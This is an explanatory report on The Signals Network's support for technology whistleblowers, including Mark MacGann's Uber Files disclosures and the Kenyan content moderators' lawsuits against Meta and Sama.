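# The Signals Network's Tech Accountability Project and the technology whistleblowers it has supported

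## What is The Signals Network, and how does it help technology workers who speak out?

The Signals Network (TSN) is a San Francisco nonprofit that helps people who reveal wrongdoing at work, usually through the press. Journalists, lawyers and whistleblowers founded it in 2017. It is unrelated to the Signal messaging app, though people can contact it there. Its help is free and can include legal advice, therapy, money and a safe place to stay. In 2021 TSN began a Tech Accountability Project for people in the technology industry. TSN's best-known cases from that industry involve Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive; Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook content in Kenya; and Anika Collier Navaroli, a former Twitter employee.

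### Founders and money

Gilles Raymond, a French entrepreneur, gave TSN about $300,000 in seed money after the sale of his company News Republic for $57 million, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *A New Collaboration Sets a Higher Bar for Working with Whistleblowers*. He still chairs the board. In 2018, Raymond argued in BuzzFeed News' *Whistleblowers Need A Safety Net, So We Made One* that no whistleblower comes through unharmed. When he asked whistleblowers what they had needed most, he was surprised that the most common answer was psychological support.

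Delphine Halgand-Mishra, the executive director, came from the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, where she had worked with the family of Jeffrey Sterling, an imprisoned CIA whistleblower. She told GIJN she was frustrated by how little help he got.

TSN is small, and its income varies widely from year to year. Tax filings collected on ProPublica's *The Signals Network Inc* show that its spending grew from about $171,000 in the year to June 2018 to $1.05 million in the year to June 2024. Its income reached $2.16 million in the year to June 2023, fell to $372,000 the next year and recovered to $730,000 the year after. TSN covered the shortfall from its reserves, and its net assets fell from $1.49 million to $571,000 in two years.

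TSN budgeted $738,000 for July 2025 to June 2026, about a quarter less than it spent the year before, according to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026). Most of the budget is for staff and consultants. The budget line for the Whistleblower Protection Program, TSN's direct support for individuals, is $105,000. TSN thanks funders including the MacArthur and Knight foundations, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and the New York Times, some of whose sources TSN has supported.

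### Why a technology worker might need help

Much of what lawmakers and reporters know about technology companies comes from people inside them. In *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*, Bloch-Wehba (2024) credits these insiders' disclosures with prompting congressional hearings, new bills and critical press coverage. Insiders who speak out often take a large legal risk.

Many technology workers have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal company information, and their employer can sue if they break it. A company can also bring a strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP), which is meant to silence a critic through the cost of the defence, so it can work even if the company would lose at trial. TSN's *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers* (2024) puts that cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars.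 Other forms of retaliation, or punishment for speaking out, include dismissal, blacklisting and harassment.

The law protects people from retaliation for some reports, which lawyers call protected disclosures. Whether a report qualifies usually depends on what it concerns and who receives it. The Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower group, counts someone as a whistleblower if they reasonably believe that their information shows lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a specific danger to public health or safety. TSN's looser definition, in its *How we support whistleblowers*, covers anyone who has publicly disclosed, or is thinking of disclosing, a threat or harm to the public interest that they came across through work. A person can therefore meet TSN's definition and have no legal protection, for instance because the harmful practice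 is lawful or because they went to a newspaper instead of a regulator.

Theranos, the blood-testing start-up that collapsed after widespread fraud was exposed, is the example TSN returns to most. In April 2014, after eight months at the company, Tyler Shultz emailed its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, to complain of doctored research and ignored quality checks. Holmes forwarded the email to the company's president, who belittled Shultz's grasp of mathematics, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Shultz later talked to a Journal reporter. Theranos then threatened him and a colleague, Erika Cheung, with legal action and financial ruin, using the NDAs they had signed.

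Shultz now sits on TSN's board, so he is not neutral about its value, but he is specific about what he lacked. In TSN's *Deciding to Blow the Whistle*, he said that he had found a good journalist by luck, had no long-term plan and should have started with a lawyer. He also thinks secrecy in Silicon Valley has got worse since then, even though the laws on NDAs have become stronger. Some agreements he has seen require employees to get the company's permission before they speak to a regulator, which he calls blatantly illegal. TIME has also reported that companies and governments now install monitoring software on employees' devices and use AI to look for unusual behaviour.

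### The Tech Accountability Project

TSN set up the project in partnership with Amnesty International in 2021, the year Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testified about the company to the US Senate. In its essay *Empowering Tech Workers*, TSN explained that it now wanted to reach workers at every level of the industry before they spoke out, as well as support those who already had. It particularly wanted to reach workers from communities with less power, who in its view are often the first to see how a product will affect people like them.

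The project had four tasks:

- inform technology workers about their rights, by country and by type of work;
- support individual whistleblowers and conscientious objectors with lawyers, counselling, safe housing, press advice and career help;
- coordinate newsrooms in several countries to investigate the industry together;
- advocate, with other groups, for more accountability in technology.

None of these is specific to technology. In a June 2022 leaflet, *Tech Accountability Project (TAP)*, TSN presented the project as its general method applied to one industry.

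That may explain why so little of the project is separate from the organization's other work today. In June 2026, The Signals Network (TSN) still described the project on its jobs page as support tailored to tech workers. But its staff list, *Our Team*, listed no post for the project in May 2026, and its Impact Report covering all of 2025 did not mention the project by name. The report lists technology and AI as one of several sectors that TSN serves.

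Two people who had worked on individual cases have also left for Psst, a nonprofit through which insiders can deposit a single piece of information without going public. According to Psst's *About Us*, they are Jennifer Gibson, who ran the Whistleblower Protection Program and co-founded Psst, and the programme's staff attorney. The Tech Accountability Project now seems to exist mainly in name, but the general programme still helps technology workers.

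### From first message to signed retainer

A worker, or a journalist worried about a source, can contact TSN through Signal or encrypted email. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, says in its profile *The Signals Network* that the first message can be anonymous. It advises writing as early as possible, because a plan is easier to make before anyone has disclosed anything.

TSN promises not to share names or content with any third party without consent, but the legal strength of that promise varies. When a client asks TSN for legal advice, attorney-client privilege covers the exchange, and a lawyer can generally refuse to reveal it even to a court. Other communications are confidential, which is a weaker protection. AIWI mentions legal privilege only for cases centred on the United States, so a worker in Nairobi or Dublin would be wise to ask about privilege first.

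TSN also tries not to hold whistleblowers' confidential information itself. TSN stated in its 2022 leaflet that whistleblowers give their information only to its partner newsrooms. This must be harder to maintain now that TSN has its own lawyers analysing whistleblowers' claims.

TSN then decides whether to take the person on. It judges each case separately and warns that help is not guaranteed. Raymond's launch article described a panel of legal experts, a trusted whistleblower and someone from the media, who would weigh the public interest of the information against the person's risk of exposure. The panel was also meant to catch impostors working for governments or the rich.

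AIWI gives the more recent limits on the cases TSN takes. National security cases are a poor fit, as are individual employment disputes of little public interest, though TSN will refer those people to specialised lawyers. It does not accept cases in which someone gathered the information illegally. Technology workers have reason to consider that last rule before copying any files, because TSN names computer crime law among the tools companies use to stop information from getting out.

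TSN represents a person only after it has confirmed this in writing and the person has signed a retainer, the contract that engages a lawyer. Until then the request is under consideration, even if the person and TSN have exchanged friendly messages. Someone who doesn't know this could meet with a reporter or their employer believing they have a lawyer when they don't.

The support depends on the case. TSN's lawyers can advise on the risks of talking to the press or find outside counsel. AIWI reports that 70% of clients get free legal representation this way. Security specialists work on the person's digital and physical safety, and therapists offer counselling. TSN staff help with interviews and, later, with the search for a new job. Sometimes nothing gets published, and TSN counts helping a person wait or drop the matter as part of its work.

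TSN also gives grants for legal, medical and other costs through its Whistleblower Protection Fund. In *289% increase in 2025!* (2025), TSN recounted that the fund was nearly empty in April 2025 and that it considered cutting services before donors responded to an appeal. The programme's $105,000 budget line comes to roughly $1,300 for each of the 79 people TSN supported in 2025. That could pay for some therapy or an emergency move, but it would cover very little of the cost of a lawsuit, so a person whose employer sues depends far more on lawyers who work for free.

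### The Tech Worker Handbook

The Tech Worker Handbook is a free website for the majority of workers with doubts about their employer who will never become TSN clients. Its stated purpose is to spare people from relying on "whisper networks" to learn how to find a lawyer, file a complaint, deal with the media or protect their personal information.

Ifeoma Ozoma, who had broken her own NDA to accuse Pinterest of racism, sexism and pay discrimination, led the work. TSN's *Tech Whistleblowing Guides* credit her as the handbook's "visionary and lead designer". Lioness, an organisation that helps whistleblowers tell their stories, collaborated on the media section, and Matt Mitchell collaborated on the security section.

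TSN compiled the legal guide, *Legal*, and regards it as the first piece of the Tech Accountability Project. Shultz and Cheung reviewed it, as did Christopher Wylie, the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower, and a group of employment and whistleblower lawyers. *Legal* covers questions that arise before, during and after a decision to speak. It quotes Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union, who has represented Edward Snowden: "Whistleblowing is inherently trouble." TSN states that the guide is not legal advice and does not claim that following it removes the risk.

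Employment law differs by country, so an American guide is of limited use abroad. In September 2023, TSN published editions for the United Kingdom and Ireland, written with local experts. *TSN announces new tech whistleblowing guides for U.K., Ireland* (2023) stresses that the guides explain the risks of whistleblowing and do not encourage it.

### Working with newsrooms

TSN's first large project, in 2018, was a collaboration of newspapers and websites. Holger Stark, head of investigations at the German weekly Die Zeit, had lost major stories at least three times because his team could not offer a frightened source enough protection. TSN proposed that reporters handle the information while TSN looked after the source's welfare.

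Representatives of more than half a dozen news outlets met in France, where each suggested subjects. They chose the misuse of big data, two weeks before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Five outlets signed up: Die Zeit, the Daily Telegraph, Mediapart, The Intercept and WikiTribune. Under the pilot, as GIJN described it, the five published a joint call for whistleblowers and took turns watching an encrypted inbox. They could refer sources to lawyers whom TSN had recruited to work for free. All five received each disclosure at the same time, decided together what to pursue and agreed on a common publication date, though any of them could decline to publish. TSN stayed out of the reporting and helped the source only after publication, so that no one could learn the source's identity through it.

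Some of the invited media declined to join. At the start, nobody could say which uses of data the group would tackle or how five newsrooms would verify a claim together. The lawyers argued at length over the wording of the call to whistleblowers because they feared that American prosecutors might treat a request for documents as incitement to a crime or to a breach of contract. The final text welcomed information from whistleblowers in the technology industry but did not mention confidential documents.

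Raymond had imagined as many as eighty media groups starting a new global investigation every few months. By September 2021, TSN had coordinated three major investigations, published by outlets including Die Zeit, El Mundo and the Miami Herald. That is respectable for an organisation with one or two paid staff, but far short of the original plan.

In 2022, TSN coordinated newsrooms in more than a dozen countries for a larger project, EdTech Exposed. The newsrooms had early access to Human Rights Watch research on the online-learning products governments had recommended during the pandemic. Human Rights Watch examined more than 160 products endorsed by 49 governments and concluded that about nine in ten handled data in ways that put children's rights at risk or infringed them. The project started from this technical research and did not centre on a whistleblower.

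In 2026 TSN supported Eyes of Iran, which revealed the Russian facial-recognition technology that the Iranian government uses, according to the *TSN Blog*. Another nonprofit, Forbidden Stories, coordinated the project, and the reporters worked from leaked documents about a program called FindFace, according to Wikiwand's *The Signals Network*.

The Signals Network no longer waits until publication to get involved. It now invites contact from people who are still deciding whether to speak out, and many more of them come to it as a result.

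### How many people get help

The figures below are TSN's own. The last column divides the people supported by the requests received in the same year.

| Year | Requests | People supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 102 | 45 | 44% |
| 2024 | 151 | 40 | 26% |
| 2025 | 556 | 79 | 14% |

The share is only a rough guide to anyone's chances, since a person supported in one year may have first written the year before. The half-year figures suggest that this is common. By the end of June 2025, TSN had counted 56 of the 79 people it supported that year but had received less than half of the year's requests. Requests can also come from people with private grievances, whom TSN refers to other lawyers. Still, requests more than quintupled in two years while the number of people supported less than doubled, so the typical applicant now has a much lower chance of becoming a client.

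Another 420 requests arrived in the first half of 2026. TSN's figures imply that requests jumped in the spring of 2025, from about 70 in the first quarter to 180 in the second, and have grown only modestly since, with 220 and 200 in the same quarters of 2026. TSN presents the rise as a continuing surge. *Big numbers. Bigger stakes* (2026) reported that requests from January to March were 219% higher than a year earlier, but that comparison is with the quarter before the jump.

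*Why requests from would-be whistleblowers are surging* (Rastello, 2026) offers several explanations on TSN's behalf. Films and famous cases have made whistleblowing more familiar and respectable. More US government employees are contacting TSN. Several people also came to TSN because ChatGPT recommended it, although TSN's director warns would-be whistleblowers against confiding in chatbots.

Technology cases do not account for the growth in TSN's caseload. Between July 2022 and September 2023, 37 technology workers asked TSN for help. AIWI reports that technology made up a third of some 40 cases in one year, apparently 2024, which would be about 13 people. TSN's *2025 in focus* reports that technology and AI together made up 11% of the cases supported in 2025, or about nine people, compared with 26% for government. If the two sources define the sector the same way, TSN helped fewer technology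 workers in 2025 than the year before, although its total caseload nearly doubled. None of the nine became publicly known through TSN, whose one public case that year was that of a former commander in a California sheriff's office.

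## What did Mark MacGann reveal about Uber, and what followed?

Mark MacGann, an Irish lobbyist, ran Uber's dealings with governments in Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 2014 to 2016. In early 2022 he gave the Guardian more than 124,000 internal documents from 2013 to 2017, when Uber was expanding into cities around the world, often in breach of local taxi laws. The Guardian shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which brought in more than 40 news organisations. They began publishing the investigation, known as the Uber Files, on 10 July 2022. MacGann identified himself as the source the next day.

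### What the documents contained

Uber planned to spend $90 million on lobbying and public relations in 2016, according to the Guardian's main story, which Portside reprinted as *Uber Broke Laws, Duped Police and Secretly Lobbied Governments, Leak Reveals*. ICIJ found that Uber executives had met public officials over 100 times in three years. Twelve of those meetings were with European Commission representatives and had never been made public. Uber also paid academics for research that supported its claims.

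One exchange concerned Marseille, where the authorities partly suspended Uber's most popular service in October 2015 after clashes with taxi drivers. MacGann asked Emmanuel Macron, then France's economy minister, for help. Macron texted back, "I will look at this personally." Hours later, the authorities said they would revise the suspension. The timing suggests that Macron intervened but does not prove it, and Uber denies that he or his staff gave it special treatment.

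Uber also obstructed investigators. Its "kill switch" cut an office's computers off from the company's servers so that officials raiding the office could not reach the files stored there. Uber used it during raids in at least six countries. As police arrived at the Amsterdam headquarters, Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, wrote, "Please hit the kill switch ASAP." MacGann was involved too, reporting during a Paris raid in March 2015 that staff had cut access at once, so the police wouldn't "be able to get much if anything". In several countries, Uber also tried to identify officials who were ordering cars to collect evidence, and could show them a fake version of the app in which the cars never arrived.

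The messages about drivers did the most damage to Kalanick. During the Paris taxi strikes of January 2016, he wanted Uber drivers to stage a counter-protest. Colleagues warned him that "extreme right thugs" among the taxi protesters might attack the drivers. Kalanick thought it was worth the risk: "Violence guarantee[s] success." The year before, masked men attacked Uber drivers in Amsterdam, and Uber staff passed the victims' police reports to a Dutch newspaper. One manager proposed to "keep the violence narrative going for a few days" before offering the government a solution. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), MacGann praised the Amsterdam staff for leaking to the press.

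Drivers lost money as well. Uber attracted them to a new city with bonuses, then withdrew the bonuses and raised its commission.

### How Uber and Kalanick replied

Uber did not defend the conduct. Its spokeswoman, Jill Hazelbaker, said the company had stopped using the kill switch against regulators in 2017, when Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick, and that 90% of its current employees had joined since then. She also said nobody at Uber had ever been happy about violence against a driver.

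Kalanick's spokeswoman said he had never suggested exploiting violence at the expense of drivers' safety. She called the kill switch a common business practice and said that it deleted no data and that Uber's lawyers had approved it. She also questioned whether some of the documents were authentic and complained that ICIJ had refused to let her examine them.

The complaint about that refusal is fair, but Uber's response makes forgery unlikely. Hazelbaker conceded that Kalanick had said much "nearly a decade ago that we would certainly not condone today", and Uber had good reason to point out any fake it found.

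### The pay dispute and MacGann's motives

Uber's sharpest criticism was of MacGann himself. He had sued the company over pay, including a bonus he said it owed him, and they settled in about May 2022. Hazelbaker said MacGann had received €550,000 in the settlement and had felt compelled to blow the whistle "only after his check cleared".

The dates don't support her. In ICIJ's *Ex-Uber lobbyist Mark MacGann comes forward as source of the Uber Files*, MacGann replied that he had first contacted Guardian journalists in December 2021, five months before the settlement, and had put no restriction on when they could use his material. CJR describes him meeting them in Geneva in January 2022 with two suitcases of devices and papers. He also denied receiving €550,000, but Uber then produced documents showing it had paid more. His lawyer answered that Uber had paid most of the settlement, but that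 a sizable part was still outstanding because of tax questions.

The same dates mean MacGann was in a legal fight with Uber when he handed over its files, so a grudge may have played some part. He has admitted to personal grievances. In *The Uber Whistleblower* (Lewis, 2022), he accuses Uber of undervaluing his work and failing to protect him from the taxi industry's anger. He received death threats, needed bodyguards and was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, which he says the job contributed to. He says he acted mainly out of remorse, because he had told governments that drivers would prosper and came to believe he had helped sell them a lie.

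None of this changes what Kalanick wrote about violence or the kill switch. MacGann's motives could have affected which documents he chose, since the files were those he had access to at Uber, and a missing email can change the meaning of the one before it. But he also handed over a great deal that embarrasses him. In one crudely worded message, he told a colleague that Uber usually entered a new market by launching and then facing a "regulatory and legal" storm.

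MacGann's recollections deserve more caution than his documents. The Brussels Times' *The Uber files, a lesson in whistleblowing* (2022) recounts that he was unaware of any wrongdoing while he worked at Uber. This is hard to reconcile with his messages during the Paris raids, even if he was following management's orders whenever he discussed the kill switch, as he told ICIJ.

### When TSN became involved

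TSN became involved after the leak. MacGann said in Nieman Reports' *‘I Felt That I Had to Correct the Record’* that the journalists had researched support organisations for him and arranged a series of video calls with them on the day he was about to be named. He chose TSN mainly because of Jennifer Gibson, its legal director at the time. In The Signals Network's *5 takeaways from our whistleblower event at Frontline Club*, he says he began relying on TSN in July 2022 and doesn't know how he would have survived without it. MacGann is not a neutral witness, since he later became a founding board member of Psst, the nonprofit Gibson co-founded, but he has no obvious reason to get the date wrong.

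He had therefore made his riskiest decisions without TSN. He first agreed to work with another group of investigative reporters, but pulled out after one of them came to his home in France and expected to drive away with all his computers and notebooks. He reached the Guardian through a friend whose sister worked there. Like Tyler Shultz at Theranos, he found a good journalist largely by luck. Nick Hopkins, the Guardian's head of investigations, spent their first call asking about MacGann's state of mind, his family and whether he understood what he was doing. For the next six months, the reporters were his main support. MacGann now thinks he should have brought in his own lawyer during that time, even though the reporters feared leaks.

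A lawyer might have prepared MacGann for Uber's reaction. On the day he came forward, Uber's lawyers wrote that they intended to sue him under the confidentiality clauses in his contract. He says the clauses set a fine of €30,000 for each day of the breach, counted from January, and he puts the total at over €40 million. At that rate, the total would have been less than €6 million by July. Uber did not sue, but it had not withdrawn the threat when he spoke to Nieman Reports. MacGann credits the lack of a lawsuit to reporters at the Guardian and the Washington Post, who warned Uber that suing him would be front-page news.

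It is uncertain whether the law would have protected MacGann. The EU Whistleblower Protection Directive can protect people who break a confidentiality agreement, including former employees, but it covers only certain areas of EU law, which do not include employment rights. People who go to the press must also meet extra conditions, such as having told the authorities first without result, or having good reason to think the authorities would not deal with the problem. MacGann, who calls the directive "extraordinarily weak", says he had tried the London mayor's office and got nowhere, which would have helped his case.

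TSN handled media requests for MacGann, gave him legal and safety support, and backed his campaign for drivers' rights. By the end of September 2022, it was publicising his first major appearance before lawmakers, in *Uber Files Whistleblower to Give Evidence to European Parliament* (2022).

### The European Parliament hearing

The Parliament's Committee on Employment and Social Affairs invited MacGann to a hearing on 25 October 2022 and originally planned to seat him on the same panel as Uber's director of EU public policy, Zuzana Púčiková. About two weeks before the hearing, MacGann threatened to withdraw.

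TSN wrote to the member of the European Parliament leading the hearing. ICIJ's *‘We co-opted democracy,’ Uber Files whistleblower tells European Parliament* quotes the letter, in which TSN argued that the joint panel would put MacGann at further legal risk and expose him to "additional, unnecessary, trauma". It added that the plan suggested the Parliament did not value or protect whistleblowers.

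The committee's chairman, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Pîslaru, gave way. The head of his staff told ICIJ that the office had rearranged the hearing so that MacGann and Uber would speak separately. The Parliament's notice, republished as Wired-Gov's *Parliament hosts Uber files whistleblower to discuss lobbying and workers’ rights* (2022), lists MacGann in the first panel with Nicolas Schmit, the EU commissioner for jobs, and Púčiková in the second with a drivers' union leader and an academic. This is the clearest case of TSN changing something for MacGann, though his threat to stay away probably mattered at least as much as the letter.

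MacGann, who spoke first, told the committee that Uber had "weaponized" its drivers and customers against politicians who tried to restrain it. He said the company had used fake identities to get into drivers' Facebook and WhatsApp groups and watch them organise, and that managers in San Francisco had forbidden staff to use the word "jobs" because drivers were suing to be recognised as employees. He also blamed governments, since EU countries competed to attract companies like Uber.

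*Uber whistleblower Mark MacGann's full statement to the European Parliament* also describes a ride MacGann took in Málaga in 2021. The trip lasted almost an hour and cost €32. After Uber's 25% commission, tax, the lease on the car, fuel and other costs, the driver expected to keep about €7. MacGann called his conversation with the driver his tipping point. The €7 figure is one driver's estimate, however, and the leaked documents end in 2017, so MacGann had much less evidence about how Uber treats drivers now than about how it treated them when he worked there.

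Members from across the political spectrum gave him a standing ovation. Púčiková then presented Uber's case, which Uber (2022) published in full. She did not defend the company's early behaviour. She said that Uber had offered drivers free insurance since 2018, and that it opposed reclassifying them as employees because they kept telling the company they didn't want this. MacGann had already told the committee that Uber in his day designed its driver surveys to produce that answer and left waiting time out of its figures on earnings. He had urged the members to ask Uber for the data behind its current claims.

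### Neelie Kroes and the national inquiries

Several members asked at the hearing about Neelie Kroes, a Dutch politician and vice-president of the European Commission until late 2014. Former commissioners could not lobby their old colleagues for 18 months after leaving office. During that period Kroes asked to join a paid Uber advisory board, and the Commission refused. According to the leaked documents, she nonetheless pressed members of the Dutch government to make the regulator and police "back off" from Uber's Amsterdam office. MacGann told colleagues in 2015 that her name "should never figure on a document". She joined the advisory board after the 18 months ended, and Uber offered her $200,000 to chair it.

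Kroes says she had no role at Uber, formal or informal, before the period ended, and that her contacts with officials were part of unpaid work for a Dutch start-up organisation, which the Commission had approved. MacGann told ICIJ that he did not believe she had broken any law. More than 20 members of the Parliament asked the Commission to investigate. The Commission passed information to the EU's anti-fraud office, which had opened an inquiry by September 2022. MacGann and Schmit cited that inquiry when they declined to discuss her at the hearing.

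Valmassoi reports in *MacGann's testimony stung Uber, but will it make any difference?* that Andreea Nastase, the academic on the second panel, made a broader criticism. She told the committee that the body advising the Commission on such cases lacked independence, investigative powers and any means of enforcement.

MacGann testified in three countries in early 2023. In February he urged the Brussels regional parliament to tighten its lobbying rules. In March he told Dutch lawmakers about their tax authorities' unusually close relationship with Uber, which has its international headquarters in the Netherlands. Documents he had disclosed suggested that Dutch officials gave the company confidential information about European discussions of its tax status, according to The Signals Network's *Uber Files whistleblower testifies to French, Dutch lawmakers*.

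Later that week, MacGann testified for two hours before a French parliamentary inquiry into Uber's arrival in France, with TSN's executive director, Delphine Halgand-Mishra, beside him. He described "an entire systemic failure" and asked for new lobbying laws. Macron, by then president, had already said he was proud of his work to bring businesses to France. The inquiry's report, published in July 2023, criticized Macron's closeness to Uber.

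### The Platform Work Directive

MacGann's main cause was the EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers work that an app or website assigns, such as driving for Uber. If a platform controls how people work, the directive presumes that it is their employer. The platform can rebut this presumption, but it has the burden of proof. Previously, drivers had to go to court one case at a time.

The Commission proposed this law on 9 December 2021. MacGann's first call with Hopkins took place between Christmas and New Year, and the public learned of the Uber Files seven months after the proposal. The files therefore did not bring the law about, and any influence MacGann had must have come while the Parliament and the member states were negotiating the text.

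MacGann may have helped the platform work law in the European Parliament, which approved its negotiating position on 2 February 2023. In The Signals Network's *Uber Files whistleblower welcomes European Parliament’s approval of platform work legislation* (2023), he praised that position for strengthening the Commission's draft. But the Parliament's negotiator, the Italian socialist Elisabetta Gualmini, did not need persuading, because she had co-written a Parliament report calling for such a law before the Commission proposed one. Although MacGann's testimony gave her side a well-informed witness and a lot of press coverage, it is hard to show that it had any further effect.

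The member states, by contrast, were moving toward a weaker presumption. The Commission had wanted it to apply when a platform met two of five criteria. At the time of the hearing, the Czech government, which was chairing the negotiations among the states, proposed a higher threshold. Schmit told the committee he worried that the states would weaken the presumption. Four months later, MacGann asked Belgium to stand up to France and other countries that he accused of weakening it.

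The EU adopted the directive in October 2024. The final text has no list of criteria. Each country must create a presumption of employment, but what counts as control depends largely on national law and practice, interpreted in light of EU case law. How much Uber's drivers gain will therefore depend heavily on where they work. The directive gave governments until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

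## What did Facebook's whistleblowers reveal, and what followed?

Daniel Motaung, a South African, worked in Nairobi as a Facebook content moderator, checking posts, images and videos against the platform's rules. His employer was Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, which dismissed him in 2019 after he organised colleagues to demand better conditions. In February 2022 he went public in TIME with TSN's support, and that May he sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta. More than 180 other moderators later filed their own case. The Kenyan courts have spent most of the time since then considering whether they can try Meta, and Sama is now going out of business.

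### What the moderators told TIME

Motaung took the job after university to support his family. His lawyers say Sama's advertisements misled applicants by using job titles such as "call centre agents" and not warning them about disturbing material, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*. He developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), severe depression and anxiety, and his epilepsy returned.

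The Signals Network's *Recap* of a 2023 conference describes the work as watching hours of graphic video each day, including beheadings. Motaung also had to meet targets he called unrealistic, and he told the conference, "I was becoming dysfunctional." Sama provided wellness counselling, but Motaung said he had needed a mental health professional.

TIME published Billy Perrigo's investigation, "Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop", on 14 February 2022. Perrigo reported that some moderators in Nairobi took home as little as $1.50 an hour, making them some of Facebook's lowest-paid workers anywhere. Employees described trauma, intimidation and the suppression of their attempt to unionise. Perrigo also suggested that a policy of prioritising speed might explain why videos inciting violence had stayed on Facebook in Ethiopia, which was then in a civil war.

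Some moderators in the later lawsuit gave similar accounts of the pay. They said they earned 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($414) a month for watching horrific material eight hours a day, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. That is roughly $2.40 an hour, assuming a five-day week.

Sama and Motaung disagree about why he lost his job. He had tried to mobilise more than 100 colleagues and form a trade union, a right that Kenya's constitution protects. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing other workers. It also accused him of putting its relationship with Meta at "great risk", which suggests that it was worried about the contract as well as his conduct.

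Two days after the article, Sama published a rebuttal titled "What TIME got wrong". It later called the claims in Motaung's lawsuit "both inaccurate and disappointing". Sama's founder, Leila Janah, who died in 2020, had defended its pay by arguing that much higher wages would "distort local labor markets". Meta said it took its responsibilities to content reviewers seriously, but that it had never employed Motaung.

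### TSN's part and Foxglove's

TSN gave legal and psychological support to Motaung and another whistleblower quoted in the article, as it announced on the day of publication in *TIME's revelations on Facebook content moderation made possible by whistleblower support* (2022). Motaung therefore had help before his story came out, though he had lost his job more than two years earlier. Mark MacGann, by contrast, turned to TSN only when the Guardian was about to name him.

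The title of TSN's announcement claims that the article depended on TSN's help. A therapist and a lawyer would clearly be useful to a traumatised worker preparing to accuse a former employer, but nobody outside TSN has shown that the claim is true.

Foxglove, not TSN, has run the lawsuit with Nzili and Sumbi Advocates, a Kenyan law firm whose Mercy Mutemi leads the case. Foxglove is a British nonprofit that campaigns and litigates against large technology companies. TSN calls it a partner and was still supporting Motaung in 2023. The division of work was sensible, because TSN could hardly have paid for a case against Meta that has now lasted four and a half years.

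Motaung filed the suit on 10 May 2022. He accuses the companies of forced labour and human trafficking, on the grounds that Sama brought workers from other parts of Africa to Nairobi under false pretences. He also alleges union-busting, irregular pay and poor mental health care. He wants:

- compensation for current and former Sama employees;
- the same health care and pay scale for outsourced moderators as for Meta's own staff;
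- protection for the right to unionise;
- an independent human rights audit of Sama's Nairobi office.

A month later, lawyers for Facebook and Sama asked the court to stop Motaung from talking to the press, arguing that he could prejudice the case. About 80 nonprofits came to his support (Nothias, 2026, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*), and he continued to speak publicly.

### Can workers in Kenya sue Meta?

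Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no jurisdiction over companies registered in the United States and Ireland. Motaung's lawyers answered that Meta offers Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in Kenya and earns advertising money there, so it does business in the country whether or not it has registered.

Meta also argued that Sama was Motaung's employer and should answer any complaint about his job. Motaung's lawyers replied that Sama acted as Meta's agent. Sama's moderators worked in Facebook's internal systems and closely with Facebook's staff, and Meta's software tracked their screen time and movements during working hours.

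On 6 February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri of the Employment and Labour Relations Court refused to remove Meta from the case. He thought it premature to strike out the claim, according to JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023). The victory was narrower than some headlines implied, because Gakeri did not find that Meta had mistreated Motaung or owed him anything.

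Motaung still had to formally deliver the court papers to Meta, which required the court's permission because Meta was abroad. The parties argued over permission and notarisation for about a year, until Gakeri gave permission in January 2024.

### The mass dismissal

In January 2023, Sama announced that it was closing its moderation operation in Nairobi, and more than 180 moderators stood to lose their jobs. Some were migrants who would also lose their work permits and might have had to leave Kenya before a court could hear their case. In March, 43 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the Luxembourg company that took over the work. Others joined the suit, so reports give totals from 183 to 187 plaintiffs.

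The moderators say the closure was punishment for organising. None of those who applied to Majorel got an interview, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The moderators' lawyers allege that Majorel, on Meta's instructions, told its recruiters to avoid people from Sama. DW's *Kenya: Facebook parent Meta not in contempt* reports that Sama gave economic reasons for leaving content moderation.

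The early rulings favoured the moderators. A judge suspended the dismissals in March 2023, and in April the labour court ruled that it could hear the claim against Meta. On 2 June, Justice Byram Ongaya held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed content with Facebook's own software. He ordered the companies to keep the moderators' jobs open, pay them and provide psychiatric care until the full hearing. According to Foxglove (2023), which called the redundancies a sham, he also saw no justification for them.

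These were interim orders, made before a trial. Kenya Law, which publishes the country's court decisions, notes that another court has since reviewed the ruling, *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). The ruling is good evidence that a judge found the moderators' account plausible, but it does not settle who employed them or why they lost their jobs.

The orders also did little practical good for the moderators, who said the companies never paid them as Ongaya had required. They asked the court to hold Meta and its contractors in contempt, but Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi refused in December 2023. He accepted that the companies had done "various things which they thought were lawful" in response to the orders.

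By then, Meta and the moderators had already tried to settle. In August 2023 they agreed to confidential mediation, which Kenya's former chief justice, Willy Mutunga, was due to lead. They had 21 days, but the talks continued until October and then failed. Mutemi accused the companies of "buying time" by repeatedly asking for extensions.

Meta had appealed against the jurisdiction rulings in both cases. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeals and held that the labour court had been right to intervene. The judges also noted that the main dispute was still undecided, according to TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya*. The $1.6 billion in that headline may be a mistake, since Ethiopian claimants in another Kenyan case want a fund of the same size from Meta.

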